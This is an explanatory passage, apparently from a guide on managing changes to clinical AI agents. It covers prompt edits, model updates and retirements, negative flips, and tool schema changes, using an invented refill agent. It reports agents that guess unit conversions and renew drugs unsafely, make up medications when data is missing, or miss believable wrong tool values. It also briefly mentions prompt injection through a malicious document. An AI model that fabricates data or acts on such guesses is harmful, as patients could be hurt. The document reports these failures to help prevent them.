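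The team also switched to a speech-recognition service that was better at telling speakers apart, so it is unclear how much the rewording helped. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction*, a tutorial on behavioural health notes, recommends small, targeted early edits for this reason.

### Five hard cases

As before, an edit counts if it could change the agent's behaviour, or who reviews its work, for some plausible patient.

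Correcting a typo in the prompt counts as a prompt update, although most corrections will probably have no effect. Alkaeed cites earlier work in which GPT-4 answered medical questions about as well when they contained misspellings. But a typo can be a wrong drug name, a misplaced decimal point or "now" in place of "not", and the person fixing it may not realise that the agent has been following the wrong version for months. The record matters because it shows when the faulty instruction was removed.

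A translated prompt counts as a prompt update, even if the translator is excellent. Every sentence is new, and words such as "should" and "must" may not have exact equivalents. In Harada's small experiment, changing the language around a question reversed none of the choices. This suggests that behaviour can stay the same after translation, but the experiment did not involve clinical instructions. If the clinic runs English and Spanish prompts side by side, it must test both and keep them consistent.

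When software fills in today's date in a prompt template, each new date is an input, so it belongs in the run record and needs no approval. But changing how the date slot works counts as a prompt update. For example, if a programmer switches the format from day-first to month-first, the model may read 5 November as 11 May and misjudge whether a blood test is overdue. Changing the slot to use the date of the patient's last visit would also count as an update.

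Adding an example case counts as a prompt update because models tend to imitate examples, including features the writer didn't intend. If the refill agent's new example shows a renewal for a patient with a slightly overdue test, the agent may start to treat overdue tests as acceptable in general. The evidence on whether examples help is mixed. In Johnson and Gaissmaier's study, the best rate fell slightly when they added examples, but the difference is small enough to be chance. In *Leveraging ChatGPT for thematic analysis of medical best practice advisory data*, examples raised agreement with human coders from 75.7% to 80.0% on one set of comments about hospital alerts and from 47.5% to 65.0% on another.

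Pasting a guideline into the prompt counts, however authoritative the guideline is. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) tested an agent that answers questions about patients with a blood cancer. It had 41 written modules of clinical instructions and normally loaded only those relevant to the question. Without the modules, its agreement with experts on the hardest questions fell from 65.1% to 53.3%, while the easiest questions barely changed. Loading all 41 at once gave 62.0%, so extra guidance did not help and may have hurt slightly. A pasted guideline also goes out of date when its publisher revises it, and nothing in the prompt will show this unless the change record names the guideline's version. (Guidelines that the software fetches for each request raise separate questions about what the agent can see.)

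### A prompt edit to the refill agent

The clinic's pharmacist complains that she receives too many requests from patients whose thyroid test is only a few weeks overdue. The prompt tells the agent to stop if a required blood test is missing. A staff member proposes adding "and this could put the patient at risk".

Before approving the edit, the clinic runs both prompts on 400 past requests, of which 200 were safe to renew and 200 were not. These are the invented results:

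| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Safe requests sent to the pharmacist | 60 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Unsafe requests renewed | 10 of 200 | 20 of 200 |

In a normal week, with 950 safe requests and 50 unsafe ones, the pharmacist would review about 95 fewer safe requests under the new prompt. Unsafe renewals would also rise from about 2.5 to 5.

The new prompt gets 11 unsafe requests wrong that the old one got right (negative flips), and gets one right that the old one got wrong. If the wording made no difference, a split that uneven would come up less than 1% of the time. In nine of the 11 negative flips, according to the run records, the agent never looked up the blood test. Under the old wording, it had to look to know whether a test was missing. The new wording let it decide first that the patient seemed to be at low risk.

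The staff member rewrites the instruction to tell the agent to look up every required test and to continue only if the test is less than 30 days overdue and the previous result was normal. This addresses the pharmacist's complaint without encouraging the agent to skip a step. It also makes explicit a clinical judgement, the 30-day limit, that the first draft had left to the model. A clinician should approve that limit because it is a safety rule written inside a prompt. The clinic then runs the 400 cases again.

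### Can a clinic test every rewording?

A clinic may reword its prompts several times a week. If each edit had to wait for a monthly committee, known faults would go unfixed for weeks. Staff might also start making edits without telling anyone, and formal control could then cause more unreported changes than it prevented.

There is a good argument against sending every prompt edit to a committee, but much of the checking can be automatic. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes running a regression test automatically, on important cases and past failures, whenever someone changes a prompt template. Hyperscribe's tests cost about $3,600 per version, or 44 cents a note including the scoring. At that price, running 100 cases once would cost $44. If that is too slow or expensive, a clinic can start with the cases that the edit is most likely to affect.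 *CASPER* (2026) describes a method for choosing them that beat random selection on software tasks.

Building the test cases takes the most work. Hyperscribe's clinicians spent 919 hours on theirs, though the team could reuse the cases for every version. A small clinic probably can't spare that much clinician time and would have to rely on its vendor's tests or share cases with other clinics.

Passing the tests doesn't prove that an edit is safe. Anthropic tested its coding product's instruction to write less internally for several weeks and saw no sign of harm. The broader tests later showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company removed the instruction four days after releasing it. It now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to that product's system prompt.

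Tests also become less informative if people keep rewording the prompt until it passes. Johnson and Naimi used failures on 25 prior-authorisation tasks to refine case-specific instructions, then used the same tasks for scoring. Opus 4.8 passed 68% of those tasks with the instructions and 48% with only the general parts of the prompt. They acknowledge that some of the difference may come from fitting the prompt to the test. A clinic can reduce this problem by hiding some test cases from whoever writes the prompt.

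This testing helps only if the agent uses the prompt that the clinic tested. The clinic can check this with a hash, a short string computed from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing even a comma gives a different one. The clinic stores the approved prompt's hash in the change record. Each time the agent runs, the software computes the hash of the prompt in use and compares the two. A mismatch means that someone has edited the prompt or that the software has loaded the wrong version.

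The software must compute the fingerprint before it fills in the date and the patient's details, or every request would set off an alarm. The fingerprint must also cover the whole template. Tafreshipour and colleagues found that developers often store a prompt in fragments and join them only when calling the model, so a check on one fragment could miss an edit to another.

Fingerprints are especially useful when a vendor keeps its prompt secret. The vendor can attach the fingerprint to every action without revealing the text, so the clinic can see which day the prompt changed and ask why. The clinic has to trust the vendor to compute the fingerprint from the prompt in use. Nobody can reconstruct a prompt from its fingerprint, so the vendor also has to keep the full text of every version for later review.

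## Model version changes

A different model may respond differently even when a fingerprint confirms that the prompt hasn't changed. A model version change alters which model answers the agent's calls or how that model generates its answers. This includes moving to a new model, moving to a new snapshot (a later version under the same product name), and changing the settings for randomness or for how much the model reasons before it answers.

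Adopting a new API version can force a change to a model's settings. Developers often lower the temperature, the usual setting for randomness, to make answers more consistent, although *Bridging the gap* (Workum, van de Sande and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that this makes no significant difference across clinical tasks. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the October 2026 version of the company's API (the interface through which software calls a model) rejects any request that sets a temperature. A clinic that adopts this version has to delete the setting from its requests, and the change record should show both edits.

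Many agents also have a fallback model, which takes over when the main one is unavailable. Choosing or replacing the fallback is a version change, and the clinic should test the fallback as carefully as the main model. If the software switches to the fallback during an outage, the switch belongs in the run records of the affected requests, because nobody has edited anything. The same distinction applies to a router, a program that picks a model for each request and may send simple ones to a cheaper model. Changing the router's rules or its list of models is a version change, but each choice it makes belongs in a run record.

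### Pinned versions and retirement

A clinic can keep the same model by requesting a pinned snapshot, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. The date shows that this snapshot is pinned, but Anthropic's newer models have names without dates, such as claude-opus-5-5. Staff can't tell from the name alone whether it will always refer to the same snapshot, so they need to check the provider's documentation.

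Microsoft's cloud service lets customers choose what happens when a new model version comes out. A deployment can move to each new default version, move only when its current version retires, or never move, in which case it stops working at retirement. The first option is convenient, but a single setting can then authorise years of changes that nobody at the clinic has tested. The last is probably safest for a refill agent if somebody tracks the retirement date. If nobody does, the agent could stop unexpectedly and leave the pharmacist with all 1,000 of the week's requests.

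Providers can retire models at short notice. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. On 30 September 2026 it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it did so on 30 November, 14 months after the date in the model's name. OpenAI promises six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but preview models may get only about two weeks. It also reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety or compliance reasons. It will shut down its August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, six months after announcing the shutdown.

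Retiring a model also limits what a later review can find out. In the blood-thinner case, the reviewer had to run the model hundreds of times. If an agent that used Sonnet 4.5 harmed a patient in October, a reviewer who started in December could no longer do this through Anthropic's API. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and hopes to make past models available again, but requests to retired models fail for now. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Most clinics will have to rely on saved outputs, so it is worth running a large set of test cases on the old model before access ends.

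### Changes the hospital may not hear about

Model retirement notices go to the provider's customers, and a hospital that buys an agent from a vendor usually isn't one. The vendor may not pass the notice on, or may not receive one if it uses the model through a cloud platform. Anthropic emails customers who use its own API, but tells those on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves. Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed version of Claude have their own retirement schedules.

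A provider can also change how a model behaves without changing its name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several ways to do this, including further training, adding a hidden system prompt, and quantization, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save money. Some changes are accidental. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes three faults at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude Sonnet 4 without any change to the API. One of them misrouted up to 16% of requests. Pinning the model version would not necessarily have protected a clinic from this, because the fault was in the systems that served the model.

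The best evidence on how often such changes happen comes from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). The researchers checked 189 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months. Each time, they requested a single token (a word or piece of a word) and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the possible choices. These probabilities can shift even when the text stays the same. The researchers found 37 suspected changes, affecting 29 endpoints and seven of the ten providers. They asked two of the providers about the changes. Both said they couldn't share details, and one added that it made changes regularly.

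All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies host, so the rate may be lower for the proprietary models that most clinical vendors use. Hourly checks with this method would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives. The method works only where the provider reveals the probabilities, and it can't show whether a change matters for patients.

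Without such access, it is much harder to tell whether a model has changed. Chishti and colleagues tested several Claude models by hand through the public website, with 25 programming prompts and three to five runs of each. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test, then failed a check for safe encoding the next day. They took this as a sign of an unannounced model change, but identical prompts also passed on some runs and failed on others, so the failure may well have been due to chance.

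### How a better average can hide new errors

Providers usually present a new model as an improvement, and on average it often is. But even when average performance improves, the new model can get cases wrong that the old model got right. These cases are called negative flips, and the negative flip rate is their share of all cases.

Suppose the example clinic tests two models on 1,000 past requests. The old model gets 900 right and the new one 930, but the new model gets 50 requests wrong that the old one got right.

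| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The negative flip rate is 50 / 1,000, or 5%. The new model fixes 80 errors and introduces 50, so accuracy rises by only three percentage points while 13% of the decisions change. Of the new model's 70 errors, 50 are new to the clinic.

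Some papers, including *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026), instead calculate the rate as a share of the cases that the old model got right, which here gives 50 / 900, or 5.6%. The gap between the two figures grows as the old model's accuracy falls, so a clinic should check which one its vendor is quoting.

The clinic also needs to know what kinds of errors the 50 are. If they are all safe renewals that now go to the pharmacist, she spends some extra time on them. If ten are unsafe requests that the agent now renews, the update may be unacceptable despite the better average. Chishti and colleagues recommend setting a separate minimum for each category of risk, for example a 95% pass rate for ordinary tasks and no failures on security checks. A clinic could do the same for blood thinners.

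Some flips will happen by chance, because the same model can answer differently on two runs. The clinic can estimate how many by running the old model twice. If 20 cases go from right to wrong between those two runs, perhaps 20 of the 50 flips were not caused by the update.

Sheng and Lu avoided this problem by having each model always choose its most probable next token. They compared old and new versions of small open-weight models on general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Average accuracy rose by 4–20 percentage points in each of the five main updates. On one programming test, however, each new version failed 10–17 of the 43–125 problems that the old version had solved. Larger models may fail fewer previously solved problems after an update, but it would be surprising if they failed none.

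If the clinic could predict which cases will flip, it could keep the old model for those. Sheng and Lu tried several warning signs, and none worked best for every task and update. On one multiple-choice test, low confidence in the new model's answer ranked a flipped case above an unflipped one 82–85% of the time, but only among cases that the old model was known to have got right. Across all cases, which is what a clinic would face, the figure fell to 59–63%, compared with 50% for guessing. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. This brought a clear net gain in only one of the three examples they describe, because the old model also made errors that the new one would have avoided.

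Fully rolling back to the old model would undo the 50 new errors in the clinic's test but bring back 80 old ones. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured losses in both directions for models that judge whether a document answers a search query. With one prompt, upgrading from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the old model's correct judgments, while downgrading lost 21.8% of the new model's. A different prompt led to far more losses for nearly every model family, so the clinic can't assume that a prompt written for one version will suit the next. The old gate threshold may not suit the new model's confidence scores either.

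### Successive versions on medical questions

*Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* (Effraimidis, Kasotas and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on the same 12 cases in April 2024 and March 2025. The cases involved thyroid lumps and early thyroid cancers, where specialists often disagree. ChatGPT changed its answer in four cases, Copilot in five and Gemini in seven. The number of answers that matched the guidelines rose from eight to ten for both ChatGPT and Copilot, and from five to six for Gemini.

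Some answers also moved away from the guidelines, but how many is unclear because the paper's counts of answers moving in each direction don't add up to its totals. The guidelines accepted two options in five of the cases, so a changed answer wasn't always an error, and some changes may be due to chance. Still, a patient who asked the same question a year later could have received different advice about surgery or radioactive iodine.

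A model can also change a lot while keeping its name. *Large language model processing capabilities of ChatGPT 4.0* tested GPT-4o on four cases from a tumour board, a group of specialists who choose treatments for individual cancer patients. Its recommendations scored an average of 0.50 in August 2024 and 0.88 in August 2025. Four cases is a very small sample, but if a record listed only "GPT-4o", both sets of recommendations would appear to come from the same model.

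The effect of a new model version on exam results varies. *Performance stability despite iteration* compared two generations of DeepSeek and ChatGPT on the 2024 Chinese medical licensing exam. ChatGPT gained about 2% and DeepSeek lost 1%, and neither difference was significant. Many individual answers could still have changed between right and wrong and cancelled out in the total score. In *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, upgrading from ChatGPT-4o to ChatGPT-5 brought similar gains in every subspecialty. For Gemini, how well the old version did on a topic was almost unrelated to how well the new one did.

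*Assessment of LLMs on basic bioinformatics tasks* gives a more extreme example from outside the clinic. GPT-5.2 was much better overall than GPT-3.5, a model several generations older, but scored 50% lower on questions about where enzymes cut a piece of DNA. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* found large differences among models released around the same time and recommends that hospitals freeze the version they use and retest before each upgrade.

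### The disappearing disclaimers

An update can also remove a behavior that nobody thought to test. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) counted how often models' answers included a warning that the model was not a medical professional. They asked each language model 500 patient questions, three times each. They also gave each model that can read images 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and skin photographs, again three times each. They ran all the tests in early 2025, so the years below are the models' release years.

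For the written questions, 26.3% of answers from 2022 models had a disclaimer, compared with 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. This trend may partly reflect which models the researchers chose, because the mix differed between years and 2022 had only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Three 2024 snapshots of GPT-4o allow a cleaner comparison. The May snapshot added a disclaimer to 11.7% of its answers about mammograms, the August one to 1.7%, and the November one to none.

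It is less clear how much the decline matters to patients. Sharma and colleagues consider it a safety problem and want a disclaimer on every medical answer. But they didn't count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer or measure whether disclaimers change what people do. People might also stop reading a warning that appears on every answer. A refill agent had few disclaimers to lose, since even GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to only 0.3% of its answers about medication safety.

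A new model version could drop an important behavior. If a clinic's old model always mentioned drug interactions without being instructed to, the clinic may not have a test for this. Before an upgrade, it helps to compare a sample of old and new answers side by side and look for anything useful that the new ones leave out.

### Staff who knew the old errors

People who work with an agent learn where it goes wrong. In an experiment by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), participants learned when to trust an AI system's recommendations and when to overrule them. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* showed that an update that made the system more accurate could still reduce the performance of the person and the system together if it moved errors to cases where people had learned to trust the system.

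Suppose that in the clinic's test, the old model's 100 errors all involve thyroid drugs, and the pharmacist who checks every decision knows this. She catches 90% of errors where she expects them and 20% elsewhere, so she misses 10. The new model makes 20 errors with thyroid drugs, of which she misses 2, and 50 with blood thinners, of which she misses 40. The new model makes 30 fewer errors in total, but the number that reach patients rises from 10 to 42.

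These catch rates are invented, and a real pharmacist would presumably adapt after a while. The harm is greatest in the first weeks, before she knows anything has changed. That is a good reason to tell staff about an update the day it happens and show them examples of the new errors.

Bansal and colleagues proposed a compatibility score, the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. The clinic's score is 850 / 900, or 94.4%. They also found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes tasks, and suggested penalising new errors during training. Later researchers have developed this idea for language models, including Echterhoff and colleagues (2024), who, as Sheng and Lu describe, trained an extra component to make a new version more compatible with the old one. A clinic that rents a proprietary model usually can't do this,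 so it has to rely on testing and on warning its staff.

### Fixed daily tests and the quality-assurance panel

A clinic can look for unannounced changes by sending the same test requests every day. Based on the figures from the clinic's test, 20 randomly chosen requests would have a 94% chance of including at least one changed decision, but only a 64% chance of including one of the new errors. Raising the chance of including a new error to 95% would take about 60 requests. Repeating the same 20 every day wouldn't help much, because a request that showed no change after the update will probably show none the next day. It is better to keep some requests fixed and rotate the rest.

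Harada designed the hardness comparisons described earlier as a quality-assurance panel for patient-facing models. A hospital would run it at set intervals and after each update, as its laboratory runs control samples to check its machines. Ten of the items are real materials, which serve as anchors, and five are concepts that come up in sensitive conversations, such as death and silence. The Bradley–Terry statistical model gives each item a score so that the probability of item A beating item B is e^a / (e^a + e^b), where a and b are their scores. Harada then rescales the scores so that marshmallow is 0 and steel is 100. For ChatGPT 5.4, kindness scored 13.7 and death scored 87.2.

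After each run, the hospital would look for items that had moved in the ranking. In principle, this could reveal a change in how the model treats sensitive concepts even if its factual answers stayed the same. The panel did detect differences between setups. ChatGPT chose the same winner in all 64 repeated pairs, while a second model, running on local hardware, did so in 58. The local model also ranked polycarbonate as harder than steel.

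But Harada never ran the panel before and after an update, so nobody knows what drift it would detect or how often it would raise a false alarm. In an earlier pilot, silence scored 50.0 for hardness, compared with 21.1 in the main run, where the margin of error was about 12 to 24. The pilot's setup may have differed, but a gap that large suggests small differences in method could look like drift. The order of the items may be more reliable than the distances between them. It is also unclear why a model that ranks silence differently would renew prescriptions differently. Harada suggests replacing these items with clinical ones, such as urgency and consent, and treating any change as a reason for closer testing. A set of actual refill requests would be more informative for the refill agent.

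### Running both models in shadow mode

For a planned upgrade, the clinic can run the new model in shadow mode while the old one still handles patients' requests. OpenAI also advises customers to run representative requests on both models before switching. If the only choices are to renew or escalate, the two models in the clinic's test would disagree on 130 of 1,000 requests. The pharmacist could review only those 130. She would find all 50 negative flips, but she would miss the 20 cases that both models got wrong, because the models agree on them.

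Shadow mode has limits. The clinic must pay for two models and block the shadow agent from sending prescriptions or writing to charts. Blocking these actions can make the test less realistic, because an agent's later steps may depend on what its earlier ones changed. Dangerous requests are also rare. If the clinic receives 50 a week, an error that affects one in 100 of them would appear about once every two weeks. The clinic also has to finish the test before the old model is retired, because the test needs both models.

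### Notice clauses

A hospital that buys its agent from a vendor can ask for notice of updates in the contract. The Health Sector Coordinating Council, a US coalition of healthcare organisations and suppliers, provides sample wording in its *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026). Under this wording, the vendor gives 30 days' notice of a planned update, with release notes and test results, and installs it in a test environment first. The hospital may delay or reject the update, and the vendor must help restore the previous version if performance gets worse.

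Under these clauses, a vendor can promise more than it can deliver. If the provider gives 60 days' notice of a retirement and the vendor owes the hospital 30, the vendor has 30 days to choose a replacement, adapt its prompts and test everything. If the model is a preview and the provider gives only two weeks' notice, the vendor can't give the hospital 30 days and would be in breach. The hospital's right to reject an update also ends when the provider retires the old model. No clause can make a vendor report a change that its provider never disclosed.

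The Health Sector Coordinating Council also recommends 12–18 months' notice before a product reaches the end of its life. A vendor could give that notice and still have replaced the model inside the product several times. The sample wording requires the hospital's approval for updates that "modify AI model architecture", but a vendor might argue that a new snapshot with the same architecture doesn't need approval. A safer contract would name the exact model version and settings, the fallback and any router, and require notice when any of them changes. The FDA has also asked how to handle updates to third-party models.

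### The cost of staying on an old version

Pinning gives the clinic time to test a new model, but the old model's errors continue in the meantime. In the clinic's test, the old model made 80 mistakes that the new one avoided. The largest improvement in Hyperscribe's tests also came from moving to newer models. The delay can matter even more if the new version fixes a safety problem, such as a weakness that lets a malicious document take control of the agent.

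*Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* suggests that a hospital can avoid losing a model when its vendor retires it by running an open-weight model on its own computers. The hospital then controls every update and can rerun the model years later for a review. But few small clinics could do this. Workum and colleagues note that it is often too expensive and that the best general models aren't available for local use.

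Most clinics should probably pin the model version and start testing its replacement well before the retirement date. Microsoft recommends that every AI application have a named owner for its model, a record of when that model retires and a tested fallback. The owner should also record any decision to postpone an upgrade, with the reason and a date to revisit it. If the old model then harms a patient in a way the new one would have avoided, a reviewer can see whether someone considered that risk or forgot about the update.

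## Tool availability and tool schema changes

An agent with an approved prompt and a pinned model can still act differently when someone changes its tools. Staff or a vendor can add or remove a tool, or edit its schema (the name, description, parameters, units or result format). They can also change the back end, which is the program or database behind the tool, without changing the schema. For example, a laboratory tool might start reading from a new laboratory's system. Comparing yesterday's tool list with today's will reveal an added tool or an edited schema, but not a new back end.

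### How a model chooses a tool

At the start of a run, the software puts the schemas of all available tools into the model's context, next to the prompt and the patient's data. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model chooses tools based entirely on this text.

The model generates its response, which can be an answer or a tool call, one piece at a time. The tool it calls depends on how well each tool's description fits the request, and it fills in the parameters according to the schema.

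An edit to a tool's description can change what happens to a patient. Suppose a clinic's laboratory tool has the description "Returns a patient's laboratory results", and someone tidying the documentation adds "during a hospital stay" because the wards use the tool most. The tool still returns results for every patient. But the refill agent's patients are at home, so the model may skip the tool and renew a prescription without checking the blood test results.

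### Experiments on descriptions and tool lists

Faghih and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 pairs of tools with the same function and description. It correctly used the first tool listed in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, so reordering a tool list counts as a change. Editing only one tool's description could make the model use it more than ten times as often as the otherwise identical tool. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) found a smaller effect on real tools, with good descriptions making them up to 260% more likely to be chosen over equivalent ones.

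*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) reports a much smaller effect from wording in a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. Out-of-date examples in the tool description lowered accuracy on 300 tasks by 1.3 percentage points, and renamed parameters lowered it by 0.7 points. Both drops are small enough to be chance. Each task had only one tool, so a worse description couldn't lead the model to choose a different one, which probably explains most of the disagreement with Faghih and colleagues. Adding a tool with an overlapping description lowered accuracy by 4.7 points. A clinic that adds a tool should retest the tasks its existing tools already handled, especially if two tools now have similar descriptions.

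Larger changes also affect stronger models. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. They altered the tools on 123 servers as real developers do. Task performance fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding and modifying tools caused the declines, while removing redundant ones made almost no difference. The tasks needed more than four tool calls on average, with about 26 tools to choose from, so one changed tool could disrupt several later steps.

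Edits meant to improve an agent's tools can make the agent perform worse. *AT-AT* (Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic ways of improving tools on simulated customer service for a telecoms company. The agent originally completed 29.5% of tasks. One method, which rewrote the tools' documentation using records of past runs, lowered this to 25.6%. The paper's own method raised it to 36.8% when it could edit both the descriptions and the code. When limited to descriptions, it reached only 31.2%, a gain that could be due to chance. One useful code edit made a tool return the customer's remaining data allowance, which the agent had previously had to work out. Changing what a tool returns can therefore matter more than changing its description.

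Renaming a tool may cause more trouble if the vendor trained the model on particular tools. In examples from *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), a model trained on sample conversations tended to keep calling the old tool after a change. A call to a tool that no longer exists does at least produce an error.

### Tool errors in health-record agents

*MedAgentBench* (2025) tests clinical agents on tasks that use FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data. Two common faults were malformed requests and answers in the wrong format. *Cura 1T* (2026) reports that further training raised a model's success rate on the same benchmark from 84.7% to 97.3%. Before that training, the model often identified the right clinical action, but the server rejected the entry it tried to write because a field was missing, a code was wrong or the contents didn't match the request.

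Agents also make errors when reading tool results. The agents in *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025) sometimes searched too narrowly and missed results, or retrieved the right records and misread their structure. If agents already struggle with the structure of a result, rearranging it is risky even when no information is lost.

*EHR-MCP* (Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) is the best test on real hospital records, but it is small. It connected GPT-4.1 to the records of Keio University Hospital in Tokyo and ran six tasks on eight patients, ten times each. The model always picked the expected tools. Its errors came from unsuitable parameters, such as the wrong date range, and from misreading long results. One tool calculated kidney function from age, sex, weight and "serum_creatinine", a parameter name with no unit.

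### When creatinine changes units

Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood. American laboratories usually report it in mg/dL and many others in µmol/L. *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026) gives the conversion: divide µmol/L by 88.42 to get mg/dL. The usual Cockcroft–Gault formula for creatinine clearance, an estimate of kidney function in mL/min, is

(140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × creatinine in mg/dL),

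multiplied by 0.85 for women.

Suppose the refill agent may renew a drug only if the patient's clearance is at least 30. A 70-year-old man weighing 72 kg has a creatinine of 2.5 mg/dL, so his clearance is 28 and his request should go to the pharmacist. Overnight, the laboratory's back end switches to µmol/L, and the tool now returns 221 for the same blood sample.

If the agent puts 221 into the formula, it gets a clearance of 0.3 and sends the request to the pharmacist. That is the right outcome for this man, but a patient with healthy kidneys would also appear to have almost no kidney function. Every request for the drug would go to the pharmacist, and she would probably notice within a day.

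The dangerous case is an agent that notices something odd and guesses. If it decides that 221 is 2.21 with a missing decimal point, it calculates a clearance of 31.7 and renews the drug. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026) found similar guesses in its best-informed setup, where the remaining errors included unit conversions that the model had invented.

A schema check is code that compares a call or a result with the format in the schema. It works well on calls. In one of the tests by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, the model failed 45 tasks after the tools changed that it had passed before, and a check could detect an invalid or incomplete call in all 45. Sending the error back to the model fixed 33 of them. But the call in the creatinine example is perfectly valid, and the result is a number, as the schema requires. Whether a check catches the fault depends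 on what else it covers:

| What the tool returns | Check of field names and types | Check that also requires mg/dL and a value from 0.2 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 221, with no unit | Passes | Stops |
| 221, labelled µmol/L | Passes | Stops |
| 221, wrongly labelled mg/dL | Passes | Stops |
| The text "221 µmol/L" instead of a number | Stops | Stops |
| 221, in a field with a new name | Stops | Stops |
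| 2.1 mg/dL, when the true value is 2.5 | Passes | Passes |

The range check works here because the two units differ by a factor of 88. It would be less useful for haemoglobin. A normal result of 14 g/dL is about 8.7 mmol/L, and 8.7 g/dL is believable in someone with anaemia, so the unit label is the only protection. *LabFactory* (2026) describes clinical calculators that check both units and plausibility, and have the model extract the inputs again if they look inconsistent.

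Agents don't reliably notice faults in their tools. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, put faults into the tools of six models in 1,920 trials on simulated tasks. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error message, but in only 58.8% when it returned a believable wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. Asking two models to check every result made no clear difference. The wrong numbers were off by 20–60%, so agents might notice an 88-fold error more often, but they could still convert the value incorrectly.

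A regression test could also miss the unit change if the clinic's test cases use saved laboratory results, because those results stay in mg/dL. The clinic needs at least one test that calls the live tool, such as one that requests results for a fictitious patient whose creatinine is always 1.0 mg/dL.

It must also coordinate the repair. If a programmer adds code that divides creatinine by 88.42 and the laboratory later goes back to reporting in mg/dL, the man's creatinine becomes 0.028 and his calculated clearance about 2,500, which would pass any minimum the clinic set.

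### When the laboratory tool disappears

Now suppose the clinic removes the laboratory tool instead. A check then has no new result to examine, but the man's chart contains a doctor's note from last year that gives his creatinine as 1.0 mg/dL. The agent may use that number, calculate a clearance of 70 and renew the drug. The unit is right and the value was once correct, so a check can catch the error only by looking at the date.

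Missing data can also lead an agent to make something up. When antibiotic records were unavailable in the Tokyo study, the model sometimes correctly returned an error, but in one case it reported that a patient was receiving two antibiotics that Masayoshi and colleagues had mentioned only as examples in the prompt.

In Kraishan's trials, a missing tool was the only fault that clearly kept agents from reaching their usual end result. They reached it in 39.9% of those trials, compared with 63.3% of trials without a fault. Liu and colleagues' finding that removals are mostly harmless is consistent with this, because they removed redundant tools and Kraishan removed tools that the task needed. Kraishan's agents also got an error when they called the missing tool. An agent whose tool has been removed from the list gets no error, so it may be even less likely to stop.

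Before removing a tool, staff should therefore find out which decisions depend on it. For the refill agent, code outside the model could require every renewal of this drug to include a creatinine result fetched during the same run, and send any request without one to the pharmacist.

### A version check for medical devices

A tool's result can also go out of date between the time the agent reads it and the time it acts. In *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents*, Gerlach and Fischer (2026) built a gateway between agents and devices such as patient monitors and ventilators. An agent can read measurements and alarms and propose a new setting, but the gateway never carries out the proposal. It ties each proposal to the version of the device state it was based on, then rechecks that version before recording an approval.

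In one test, the gateway rejected a proposal based on version 1 of the device state because version 2 had become current. This was one of only 14 test sequences, which also covered late, invalid and missing data. The gateway handled all 14 as intended, but the tests used simulated devices and no hospital network. The check is ordinary code, so it should behave consistently on those sequences, but the results are little evidence of how it would handle the timing problems of a busy ward.

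The clinic could copy the idea by storing the version of the chart and tool list that the agent read, and stopping the renewal if either has changed. This would not have caught the creatinine fault unless the laboratory had also updated a version number. Gerlach and Fischer's gateway separately checks for such faults with a list of known codes and units. When a second device simulator sent 11 measurements with unfamiliar codes, the gateway labelled all of them unknown.

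### Outages

An hour-long outage of the laboratory tool, like a switch to a fallback model, belongs in the run record of every request it affected, even though it isn't an edit. Otherwise, a reviewer would see a renewal without a blood test and might blame the prompt. If staff respond to the outage by switching the agent to a backup database, that switch is an edit and needs a change record.

The record should distinguish a search that found no results from one that the tool could not complete. Some tools return an empty list in both cases, and an agent could wrongly conclude that the patient has no abnormal results. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that audit patient records, logs every tool call so a reviewer can replay it. In a working clinic, the same call may return newer data a month later, so the log must also keep the original result.

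### Tools that a vendor hosts

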